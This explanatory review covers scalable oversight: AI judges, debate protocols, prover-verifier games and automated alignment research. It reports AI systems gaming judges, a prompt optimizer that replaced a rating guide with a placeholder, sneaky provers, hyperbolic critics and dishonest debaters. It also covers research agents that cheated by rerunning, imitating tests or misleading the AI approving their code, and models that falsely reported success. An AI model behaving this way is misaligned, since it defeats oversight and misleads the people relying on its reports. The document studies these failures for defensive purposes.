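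The answers that fooled the judges were mostly ordinary mistakes. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The 1.5-billion-parameter model worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, then gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41. The best judge scored this answer at 0.82 out of 1. Among 220 answers that had fooled a judge, 127 used the wrong method, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 were based on a misreading of the problem. Five were correct, but the automatic marking had misread them.

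Wang also found less transfer between judges than Zhou had. Errors that fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge rarely fooled the 3-billion-parameter Llama judge, but errors that fooled the larger Qwen judges sometimes did. Perhaps weak judges fall for errors that a different judge would catch, and only a model trained against a fairly good judge has to find errors that other judges also miss.

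The evidence leans towards the judge's own ability, rather than its lead over the model, as the explanation for how soon it is fooled. The smaller model fooled the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge 3.5 times sooner than the larger model fooled the 7-billion-parameter one, although the first judge had the bigger lead over its model. With only 12 pairs, Wang could not separate the two explanations statistically. Nearly all the judges were at least as capable as the models they judged, but the 2022 dispute was about AIs more capable than their judges.

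The experiment was also limited to one task, very small models and two to four runs per pair, and it had no penalty for drift. Rewarding correct answers directly raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points but the smaller one's by only 2.2, which could be chance. The smaller model's failure to improve therefore can't be attributed to its judges, but they can explain why its accuracy fell, since it stayed at about 32% when the reward was accurate.

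These accuracies are for the model's single most likely answer. Randomly sampled answers did improve at first. Under the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the accuracy of the larger model's sampled answers rose 23 points in 50 steps, because training made the model give its already likely answers more often. A developer who watched only the sampled answers could have mistaken this for learning. Rewarding correct answers had much the same early effect.

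### Falsehoods within reach

The convincing falsehoods in these experiments were close to what the models already wrote. Wang gives two wrong answers that the smaller model produced, before training, to a problem about city populations. The judge accepted one of them with a score of 0.32, just above its cutoff of 0.24. After 22 steps of training, the model gave another wrong answer to the same problem, which scored 0.68.

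So the quantity to worry about is f(1 − p), the share of the generator's outputs that are already convincing falsehoods. In Zhou's main experiment, this share was about 52% before any training, while correct answers that the judge accepted made up 20% of outputs.

But the starting share doesn't determine the outcome. Dorner and colleagues' ideal optimizer only removes rejected outputs, so it can never make an accepted correct answer less likely. About 15% of the smaller model's sampled answers were correct before training, and its judges accepted 80% of those, so the ideal optimizer would have left at least 12% correct. Under the 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge, fewer than 4% were correct after 50 steps. The results differ partly because Wang rewarded higher scores, not just acceptance. The model had also picked up habits that the judge scored highly, and it applied them to problems it used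 to get right.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) found that when a judge rewards a single wrong answer, the model memorizes it for that question only, but a consistent mistake about a whole category carries over to new questions. One judge wrongly rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, and the model learned to answer "I don't know" to 98% of new questions of that kind. It could still name the capitals, and got 94% of them right when the researchers blocked that reply. Changing only those 12 verdicts by hand raised the refusals from 5% to 90%. These were false rejections, but a model would presumably learn an error just as well from a judge that consistently accepts it. A judge with a million scattered blind spots could therefore do less harm than a judge with one that follows a rule.

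Chance also affects which falsehoods training reaches. Zhou repeated the main experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, changing only the random choices. In three runs f rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82, and in the other two it did not rise. All five runs had the same judge and starting model, so the same convincing falsehoods were available in each.

More capable searchers can find falsehoods that nobody thought to count. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an AI that repeatedly rewrote a second AI's instructions for rating software, so that the second AI's ratings would match those of human experts. The first AI proposed replacing the whole rating guide with a placeholder. The second AI then returned text without ratings, and the scoring program silently filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. Because the human ratings averaged close to 3,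 the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the placeholder as its best version of the instructions.

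## Critics, debate and judges trained on false solutions

In most of those experiments, the generator learned while the judge stayed the same. The reply about scrutiny depends on the judge being able to improve too. Researchers have tried giving the judge a rival AI that looks for mistakes, and retraining the judge on solutions that another AI wrote to fool it. Either method raises precision if it lowers f, the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts, by a larger factor than it lowers τ, the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts.

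### Checking one step of a long argument

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AIs answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which AI gave the more useful true information, and training rewards each AI only for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

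One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose an AI states how many primes there are below 2^40, which is about a trillion. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but can't test a trillion. In a debate, the AI must also state how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is false too, and a rival AI points to that half. The first AI must then split that half the same way. After 40 rounds only one number is left, and the judge tests it.

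A judge working alone might have believed any of billions of false totals. With a debate, the judge rejects all of them, provided that the rival always points to a false half and the judge makes no mistake at the end. Each round halves the part in dispute, so doubling the length of the argument adds only one round.

Irving and colleagues also describe the advantage using complexity theory. An efficient judge working alone can settle problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They call this only an analogy because real AIs don't debate perfectly. In a small experiment, two AIs competed to persuade an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4%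 to 88.9%.

In the 50-step proof, suppose a rival spots each error 90% of the time, and the careless judge, who tolerates one wrong alternative at every step, always recognizes an error once the rival points to it. A proof with m errors then survives with probability 0.1^m, so on average about 116 wrong proofs survive instead of a million billion. But a capable generator's wrong proofs usually contain a single error, and one in ten of those survives. The rival therefore reduces the number of convincing falsehoods by a factor of 10^13, but reduces f for that generator only by a factor of ten.

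### Errors that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics questions with human debaters and judges. New rules dealt with evasive and ambiguous debaters, but the researchers found no answer to what they called obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments with a fatal error that neither debater can locate, though both know the conclusion is wrong.

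They give a recipe in formal logic for defending a false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Because F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false. It is the second if A is true and the first if A is false, but nobody knows which. The debater can split each assertion into two more in a similar way, and again exactly one of the four is false. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

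The honest debater can only guess where to attack. If the judge checks n of N claims at random, the false conclusion survives with probability

f = 1 − n/N

With 1,024 claims, f is 99.9% after one check and about 90% after 100 checks. Getting f down to 5% takes 973 checks. Ten more rounds of splitting give about a million claims, and f is then 99.99% after 100 checks. The dishonest debater doesn't have to write out the million claims, because the debate follows only one path through them.

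An obfuscated argument confines its error to one place, so scrutiny removes falsehoods only in proportion to the number of checks, which is far slower than halving them at every step. Probabilistically checkable proofs avoid this problem by spreading any error over the whole text. Arguments with some redundancy are also safer. If a conclusion fails only when at least a tenth of the supporting claims are wrong, 50 random checks miss the problem about 0.5% of the time.

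The judge could refuse to believe any long argument in which every step matters, but that would lower τ, because honest arguments often have the same form. Barnes and Christiano started writing out an honest argument for one of their physics questions, and it had around 30 claims when less than half of it was written. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single claim. A dishonest opponent could always object that there must be an error somewhere.

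The evidence that this happens in practice is informal. Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, but a commenter who asked whether other experts could find the flaws was told that nobody had tested this systematically. Some of these arguments may also be easy to recognize. An efficient test can show that a large number isn't prime without finding its factors, and a dishonest debater might then make two claims, that the number has no factor below X and that it has none above X. Anyone who reliably knew which claim to attack could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this particular trick.

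### Putting odds on each claim

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the critic's job. One AI, the prover, still breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to state how likely each claim is to be true, rather than find the false one. The prover must then pick a claim and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. If the prover is right, it gains the size of the estimator's error, and if it is wrong, it loses the same amount.

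Suppose an argument has ten claims and one of them is false, but neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false, so the conclusion is false. If the prover picks a claim and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 the nine times in ten that it is right and loses 0.9 the other time. On average it gains nothing, so obfuscation no longer helps it. If all ten claims are true and the estimator still says 90%, the prover gains 0.1 every time, so an estimator that casts doubt on a sound argument loses.

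A full debate has several rounds. In each round, the prover breaks the disputed claim into smaller ones. A human judges the last claim directly. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so an honest prover can recover whatever it lost earlier to a lying estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator with not much more computing power than the prover can keep a dishonest prover's average gain close to zero. An honest prover can beat any estimator, but only under two conditions.

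The honest prover must be able to answer every claim in its own argument, and the argument must be *stable*. An argument has stability ρ (the Greek letter rho) if, when each claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. To reject the conclusion outright, the estimator must then be off by at least 1/ρ on some claim, and the honest prover can win on that error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. Overturning the majority means doubting a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. In a 50-step proof where every step must hold, a 2% doubt about each step can be enough to reject the conclusion, so ρ is 50.

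If an argument isn't stable, the prover loses even when it is right. The protocol therefore keeps f low by letting τ fall, which is the safer way to fail. The theorem also doesn't protect against a blind spot in the human judge, because it assumes the human's verdict on the last claim is correct.

An honest prover's guaranteed margin is also small, only 1/ρ^(d + 1), where d is the number of levels of claims. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096. The estimator's errors must be smaller still, and the proof's bound on the estimator's computation grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, which for an error of 1/4,096 is a factor of about 17 million. The bound also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims at each level. For ten claims, that factor is about a billion. An estimator might need far less computation in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee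 it. An earlier version of the theorem defined stability in a way that made the main proof fail, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

A proof that honest play is an equilibrium, in which neither AI gains by changing its strategy, doesn't show that training will reach it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained provers and estimators to play this game. The agents ended up exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or using strategies that conveyed no information, rather than playing honestly.

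### The same answers with more help

The theorems don't establish how much a critic helps a real judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured this by giving judges different amounts of help with the same answers. A stronger model proposed each answer and a weaker one judged it. The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 collection, where an answer must match a hidden grid exactly. The judge saw the answer alone, with the proposer's defence, with one critique, or with a full debate. The critic was a second copy of the stronger model and could agree with the proposer.

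In three of five pairings, a full debate cut false acceptances by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points compared with hearing only the proposer's defence. These figures are shares of all answers, including correct ones. Dividing by the number of wrong answers gives an approximate value of f, and dividing by the number of correct answers gives an approximate value of τ. Each cell shows f, then τ.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Answer only | With defence | With one critique | Full debate | Critic's own verdict |
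|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64%, 94% | 61%, 95% | 30%, 95% | 33%, 95% | 27%, 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 36%, 83% | 49%, 99% | 24%, 100% | 22%, 100% | 22%, 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 40%, 65% | 70%, 96% | 49%, 99% | 47%, 99% | 51%, 97% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 40%, 95% | 42%, 93% | 46%, 95% | 42%, 95% | 53%, 96% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 32%, 79% | 38%, 84% | 32%, 83% | 43%, 88% | 37%, 84% |

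In the first three rows, debate lowered f by 23 to 28 points compared with the proposer's defence, and the judge lost no more correct answers than before. A single critique produced nearly all of this reduction. In those pairings, the verdicts after one critique and after a full debate agreed 94% to 99% of the time.

The benefit is less uniform when compared with judging the answer alone. The Claude judge accepted more wrong answers with a critique than without one. But its precision still rose from 71% to 76%, because it also accepted more correct answers. Without a critique it had rejected a third of them, perhaps because it could solve only 29% of the puzzles itself, and with one it accepted most of those. For the Gemini judge, f fell, and a separate breakdown by Elasky and colleagues puts the fall at 20.5 points, which is larger than in the table.

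The Qwen pairing in the first row gives a rough estimate of how much extra scrutiny improves selection toward truth. Judging the answer alone used about 21,000 tokens per problem. Adding one critique raised that to 31,000 and multiplied τ/f by a little over two, which is about 1.1 bits of selection toward truth. A full debate used 60,000 tokens, about twice as many as one critique, and added no further selection. By comparison, the scale a commenter invented in 2022 needed 8.5 to 10 bits from every doubling of review time. If only one answer in ten were correct and the acceptance rates stayed the same, one critique would raise precision from about 14% to 26%.

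The last column suggests why the gains stop. After hearing the critic, each of the first three judges accepted wrong answers about as often as the critic did. The judge had in effect adopted the critic's verdicts, including on the errors the critic missed, and further rounds of argument between the same two models gave it no new information. In the other two rows, the critic accepted more wrong answers than the judge did alone, so it could do little to help the judge.

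Extra argument doesn't have the same effect without a critic. When Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a second proposer that defended its own answer, the larger Qwen judge improved by an amount that could be due to chance, and the smaller one got worse.

### Judges that check and judges that summarize

A good critique helps only if the judge tests it. In one programming problem, the task was to build a tree with a requested total, and the proposer's code accepted totals that no tree could have. Without a critique, the judge reran the examples from the problem statement and approved the code. After the critic explained what the smallest possible total was, the judge made up a new case with three nodes and a requested total of 3, found that the real total would be 5, and rejected the code.

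The gpt-oss judge, by contrast, accepted a faulty program with 99% confidence, even though the critic had correctly warned that the program failed when its input was 0. It printed 4 in that case instead of 1. The judge's table of checks included a special rule for 0 that was not in the code.

Elasky and colleagues measured how common this was by having an AI read the judges' reasoning and record whether each correct verdict rested on the judge's own checking. It did in 78% to 100% of cases in the three pairings that benefited. The gpt-oss judge checked for itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The smallest Qwen judge also checked less when it had a critic. No human reviewed these labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the drop for gpt-oss is large.

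Telling a judge to be more suspicious can backfire too. Elasky and colleagues removed the standard prompt's instructions to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to build an independent test before deciding. They also tried a larger judge. They scored each version by macro-F1, which averages the judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers and has a maximum of 1.

| Judge of Qwen3.5-122B's programs | Answer only | With one critique |
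|---|---|---|
| 35 billion parameters, suspicious prompt | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| 35 billion parameters, plain prompt | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 122 billion parameters, suspicious prompt | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 122 billion parameters, plain prompt | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The smaller judge did better alone when its prompt didn't tell it to be suspicious. In one case under the suspicious prompt, the judge rejected a program that both debaters had rightly called correct, citing a bug that the preceding line made impossible. With a critique, neither the prompt nor the size of the judge made any difference. So part of debate's apparent benefit came from comparing it with a badly prompted judge. A full debate beat the proposer's defence by 7.3 points with the plain prompt, compared with 14.0 with the suspicious one. For gpt-oss, results were worse with the plain prompt, partly because the judge more often returned verdicts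 in the wrong format.

In an earlier experiment by the same group, debate seemed to make judges far more gullible, an effect that Elasky and colleagues traced to faulty tasks. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, f was 90% with debate and 30% without it. An automated review flagged problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks. In one task, a range of ten days included both its first and last day, but the tests required a series of nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge accepted them. The tests counted these programs as wrong, so some of the "convincing falsehoods" in the results were correct.

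### A critic in the training loop

Elasky and colleagues measured verdicts on fixed answers. When the verdicts become training rewards, both the proposer and the critic can learn to exploit the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes experiments on competition mathematics using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI supplies the reward. One AI proposed a solution, a second attacked it, and an AI judge decided whether the solution was correct. After training, the developers would keep only the proposer's solutions and discard the rest of the debate.

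Every model trained against a lone judge learned to fool it. The model's reward kept rising, while its accuracy rose and then fell. With a critic, accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed there. Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the best accuracy under a lone judge and the best accuracy with the true answers as the reward. If those two figures were 60% and 80%, for example, training with a critic would reach about 69%.

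The critic also caused problems because it was rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the solution was correct. It pointed out real mistakes, but it also used bold and capital letters and claimed that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. Accuracy collapsed in early experiments that set no length limit on the critic's visible messages. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) therefore prompts the critic to write no more than 150 words, though its private reasoning has no length limit.

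If a critic can talk the judge out of anything, both f and τ fall to zero and the generator has nothing to learn from. The length limit prevents this but may also keep the critic from explaining a subtle flaw, a drawback Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge. They also point out that debate gives accurate verdicts only if both AIs are trying to win, and that already misaligned AIs could easily collude to fool the judge.

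### Judges that learn from the solutions that fooled them

Instead of adding a critic, a developer can show the judge the falsehoods it misses. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI on school mathematics problems with known answers. They repeated two stages:

1. They trained a small model, the verifier, to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
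2. They trained a larger model, the prover, against that verifier. A prompt told the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. In the helpful role it earned most for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones.

The prover's new solutions then went into the next verifier's training data, and both models started again from their original weights.

Each new verifier was generally harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by training separate provers solely to attack each verifier, stopping after 8,000 steps. When the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's computing power, two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until the fourth round of retraining. When it had a hundredth, no attack succeeded after the initial round. Convincing falsehoods presumably still existed for that verifier, but training didn't find them within 8,000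 steps.

The errors that did get through became smaller. Early sneaky solutions contained several obvious mistakes and irrelevant remarks. A later one, about sharing the cost of paint, was sound except that it gave 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which raised the number of gallons to buy from three to four.

A verifier can also appear to improve by learning to recognize style instead of correctness. This works if helpful and sneaky solutions differ in style, because helpful solutions are mostly correct and sneaky ones mostly incorrect. In the first round, a very small model could learn to tell the two apart almost perfectly. By the last round it did little better than chance, so style no longer revealed which solutions were correct. Under a different reward scheme, the two styles stayed distinct, and later verifiers were not consistently harder to fool.

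Kirchner and colleagues then tested whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. Seventy-five people gave nearly 16,000 verdicts, with a limit of 45 seconds per solution. When training rewarded the prover only for correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable, and people judged them less accurately and more slowly. In the prover-verifier game, people's accuracy on the helpful prover's solutions rose from round to round. By the end, it matched their accuracy on the untrained model's solutions, and the prover solved more problems than that model did. It still solved fewer than the prover trained only for correctness, a shortfall the researchers call a legibility tax.

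The game made honest solutions easier for people to check, but people got worse at judging the sneaky ones as the rounds went on. The second result comes from a pilot with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have influenced it. If it holds, retraining lowered f for the verifier but raised it for people, who had not seen the earlier falsehoods.

Part of the legibility tax may come from using one text both to find the answer and to explain it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates these tasks. One model solves the problem, and a second, the translator, learns to rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check. The solver doesn't change, so it doesn't lose accuracy. The rewritten solutions looked easier to follow, but nobody has yet measured whether people check them more accurately.

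### The gap between generator and judge

Kirchner and colleagues also varied the verifier's computing power relative to the prover's. The method worked when the verifier had roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. A verifier with a ten-thousandth made training unstable and led the prover to write nonsense, while one as powerful as the prover didn't become harder to fool. The researchers suspect that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though poorly chosen training settings could also explain both failures.

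Debate seems to help little when the judge is as good as the critic or too weak to test the critic's claims. With five pairings, Elasky and colleagues could not separate the effects of these two conditions from the effect of general ability. A later account by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds a set of mathematics problems and describes the result as a threshold, with debate helping only judges above a certain level of capability.

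A 2025 study by Joshua Engels and co-authors, summarized by Elasky and colleagues, measured the gap most directly. The study compared four contests between an AI and its overseer, including debate, a war game and a search for hidden faults in code. For a given difference in skill, the overseer was most likely to succeed in debate. In all four contests, the overseer succeeded less often as the AI being overseen grew stronger.

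Before anyone relies on a critic, Elasky and colleagues recommend testing whether it tells right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Both tests require answers already known to be right or wrong. Kirchner's method does too, because its verifier learns from labelled solutions. Developers have such answers for programs and puzzles but nothing comparable for alignment proposals, and people will most want help with the proposals that are hardest for them to label.

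## AI-run alignment research in 2026

AIs now do some of the alignment research that Leike hoped to delegate in 2022. They propose training methods, run experiments and write up the results. The 2022 dispute was about whether people could judge a single proposal. Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about what they call an overall safety assessment, which uses many pieces of research to estimate how likely the next AI is to be scheming, meaning it secretly pursues a goal of its own. If the estimate is low, the developer deploys that AI, which then helps to assess its successor.

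Bowkis and colleagues assume that none of the AI researchers is sabotaging the work. They argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong.

The argument starts from how hard different research tasks are to supervise. Experts can agree on whether a proof is valid, and almost anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus. It is much harder to say what an experiment on a weak model implies about a stronger one. Alignment researchers face that question constantly, because they can't safely put a powerful AI where it could do serious harm and watch what happens. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much these show.

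If people's judgment on such tasks is flawed in a consistent way, an AI that learns from their verdicts will repeat the flaws, and reviewers who share them won't notice. Human researchers make undetected errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's errors to be harder to find. Training for approval removes the errors that reviewers can see. An AI may also make mistakes that no human would, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Some of its arguments may be too hard for any human to follow.

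Other sciences have recovered from errors of judgment because later experiments exposed them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, and abandoned the idea only after new experiments and a new theory. Alignment researchers might not discover such an error until a dangerous AI has been deployed.

### Ten papers with one assumption

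An assessment can mislead even if every paper behind it is accurate. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all find no sign of scheming but rely on the same theory of how AIs behave.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance an AI is scheming, and that ten papers each report a test that a safe AI always passes and a scheming AI passes half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming AI has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so ten passes lower the chance that the AI is scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the theory shared by the papers is false, in which case a scheming AI would pass every test. Ten passes then lower the chance of scheming only to about 9%, and a hundred more papers of the same kind would barely change it.

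AI-run research makes such links more likely, because copies of one model share weights and training data, and all AIs trained against the same reward model pick up its biases. The AIs also produce far more papers than people can compare. Some links are easy to spot, such as two papers using the same technique, but others may be unknown to everyone involved.

### Selection without counting

All of this requires only that training removes noticeable errors faster than errors reviewers miss, regardless of how many misleading proposals are possible. Suppose an AI writes 100 reports, of which 60 are correct, 20 contain plain errors and 20 contain subtle errors. Reviewers accept every correct report, 10% of those with plain errors and 90% of those with subtle ones. Training for approval then eliminates 18 of the plain errors, either by correcting them or by replacing them with subtle ones.

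| | Correct reports | Reports accepted | Wrong reports accepted (f) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 80 | 50% | 75% |
| Plain errors become correct | 78 | 96 | 83% | 81% |
| Plain errors become subtle | 60 | 94 | 86% | 64% |

f rises in both cases, but the accepted research becomes less reliable only in the last row, as it did in Zhou's experiments on school mathematics.

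The evidence that AIs make such errors is stronger than the evidence that reviewers can't detect them. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. They acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

### Ten failures with fixed tests

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten known failures, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train a small model out of it. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. It kept trying for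 up to 48 hours and could see the other agents' results.

The score came from three to five public tests of the failure. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

(score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the cube root. A method that achieved 40% on two tests and nothing on the third therefore scored zero, instead of the 27% an ordinary average would give. They also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. The agents knew which tests counted but never saw the test questions.

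The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on another test the agents didn't know about. Chen and colleagues then picked a leading method for each failure and tried it in simulated conversations run by an AI auditor. The chosen methods reduced almost all the failures, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimized a single test instead of several, the improvement didn't generalize.

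For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. That average includes three failures for which no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check. For the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours. The researchers also had to submit each idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents could revise theirs after every result. The agents' score is the best of roughly 150 noisy ones, so it is somewhat inflated.

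Chen and colleagues therefore suggest dividing the work, with people choosing the tests, agents searching for promising methods, and people refining what the agents find. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with the $150 an hour they paid the researchers. The agents did no better when they started from a human idea.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on an automated safety audit, close to the released model's 72%. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for that same audit, so the 65% may partly reflect what the audit happens to reward.

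Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) and excluded those results. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent built training data that imitated the tests, and in eight it tried to mislead the AI that approved the code. Only one of the cheating attempts, a lucky rerun, ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted.

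The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitoring caught. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which also approved their code in advance and made the final check on suspicious cases. AI judges often miss the errors of models that resemble them. If the monitoring caught half of the cheating, the true rate would be about 5%. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

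### Who chooses the tests

In these experiments, people had already decided which failures mattered and which tests measured them. Bowkis and colleagues consider this the hardest part of the work to supervise. A method that only seemed to work would probably have failed the hidden test, but nobody has such a test for whether a new theory of scheming is right.

Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to such open-ended research, and that they chose their task partly because it avoids the danger Bowkis and colleagues describe. The two papers therefore don't contradict each other, but they could conflict later if AIs also start to design the tests. A flaw in a test would then affect every method that an agent optimized against it.

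Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, such as the ten-failure experiments, they check whether a score improved. In "normal science", they also have to interpret experiments, but a bad interpretation usually makes predictions that later experiments contradict. In "conceptual" work, they can only think and argue. Carlsmith puts philosophy and forecasts of the distant future in this group, where people have a weak record of reaching agreement.

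Much alignment research is normal science by this standard, and experiments on AI models are unusually quick and easy to run. But Carlsmith considers the case for an AI's safety partly conceptual, because someone has to combine the results of many experiments into one estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues identify this step as a source of false confidence.

Carlsmith is still fairly optimistic. The AIs only need to match top human researchers, which makes their work easier to evaluate than a far more capable AI's. People could automate the experimental research first, then use it to find better ways of evaluating the rest. They can examine how an AI works as well as what it produces, much as a reader might trust a physics textbook because of who wrote it. For example, they could train an AI on easy problems, see whether it does well on harder ones that people can still check, and use the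 result to predict how it will do on problems nobody can check. An AI that deliberately behaved well only on the checkable problems would defeat this method.

Companies also need reliable AI work in other fields, so they have a commercial reason to improve how they evaluate it. Carlsmith warns that this incentive may not be enough for alignment. A company can repeat a failed training run, but it may not get a second chance after a mistake about whether an AI is safe.

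One commenter on the essay doubted that the plan would save much time, arguing that people haven't automated the research if they still have to make sure all the pieces fit together. Carlsmith replied that people could review the work as it appeared and step in only when they found a problem. That would keep the research fast, but only if the reviewers find the problems.

### How many errors reviewers find

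Reviewers miss most errors even in ordinary research. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarizes three trials in which researchers sent human reviewers manuscripts with planted errors. On average, the reviewers found two of eight errors in one trial, about a third of the ten errors in another, and 2.6 of nine in the last. In the trial with ten errors, 68% of reviewers didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. Short training courses improved reviewers' performance only slightly.

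*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test on a paper that an AI had written about its own work predicting the effects of protein mutations. The researchers planted errors that misrepresented the code or the results, and gave eight reviewers an hour each. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the full research record and an AI that could search it and answer questions.

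| | Paper and code | With record and AI auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per reviewer | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Different planted errors found per reviewer | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The four reviewers without the auditor found one planted error between them. The fourteenfold difference is a rough estimate because so few people took part, and some of the reports that matched no planted error may describe real errors. In one session, an AI auditor found that the original AI had downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid. The researchers then reran the project from an earlier stage.

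Audits of AI research seem to be much more accurate when the auditors have the research record. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a study by Luo and colleagues in which audits were right 53.7% of the time from the manuscript alone and 81.5% with the working files. The cases were balanced between sound and flawed work, so guessing would have scored about 50%. If the auditors erred equally often on both kinds, they had about 0.2 bits of selection toward truth with the manuscript alone and about 2.1 with the files.

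Experts have also reviewed a large collection of AI-written papers with no planted errors. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had an automated system write 166 papers on AI, 13 of them on safety and alignment. Volunteers with access to the code and logs wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of the papers. They reported integrity problems, such as invented results or methods that didn't match the code, in 39 of those 140 papers (27.9%).

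These reports were much more common in reviews that rated the paper poorly. Reviewers reported problems in 43.5% of the reviews with the lowest rating, but in only one of the 50 with a rating of 6, which was the usual threshold for acceptance and the highest rating anyone gave. Better papers may have had fewer problems, or reviewers may have lowered their ratings when they found one. Some papers may also have earned a 6 because their problems were well hidden. The study's data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because nobody knows how many problems the reviewers missed. An AI reviewer gave an average rating of 5.00, compared with 3.23 from the human reviewers.

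Some AI research is wrong or weak in ways that experts easily recognize, so it doesn't convince them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports reviews of two AI-written papers by researchers who had earlier written papers on the same topics. The reviewers gave the AI-written papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. One reviewer objected that the AI had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could.

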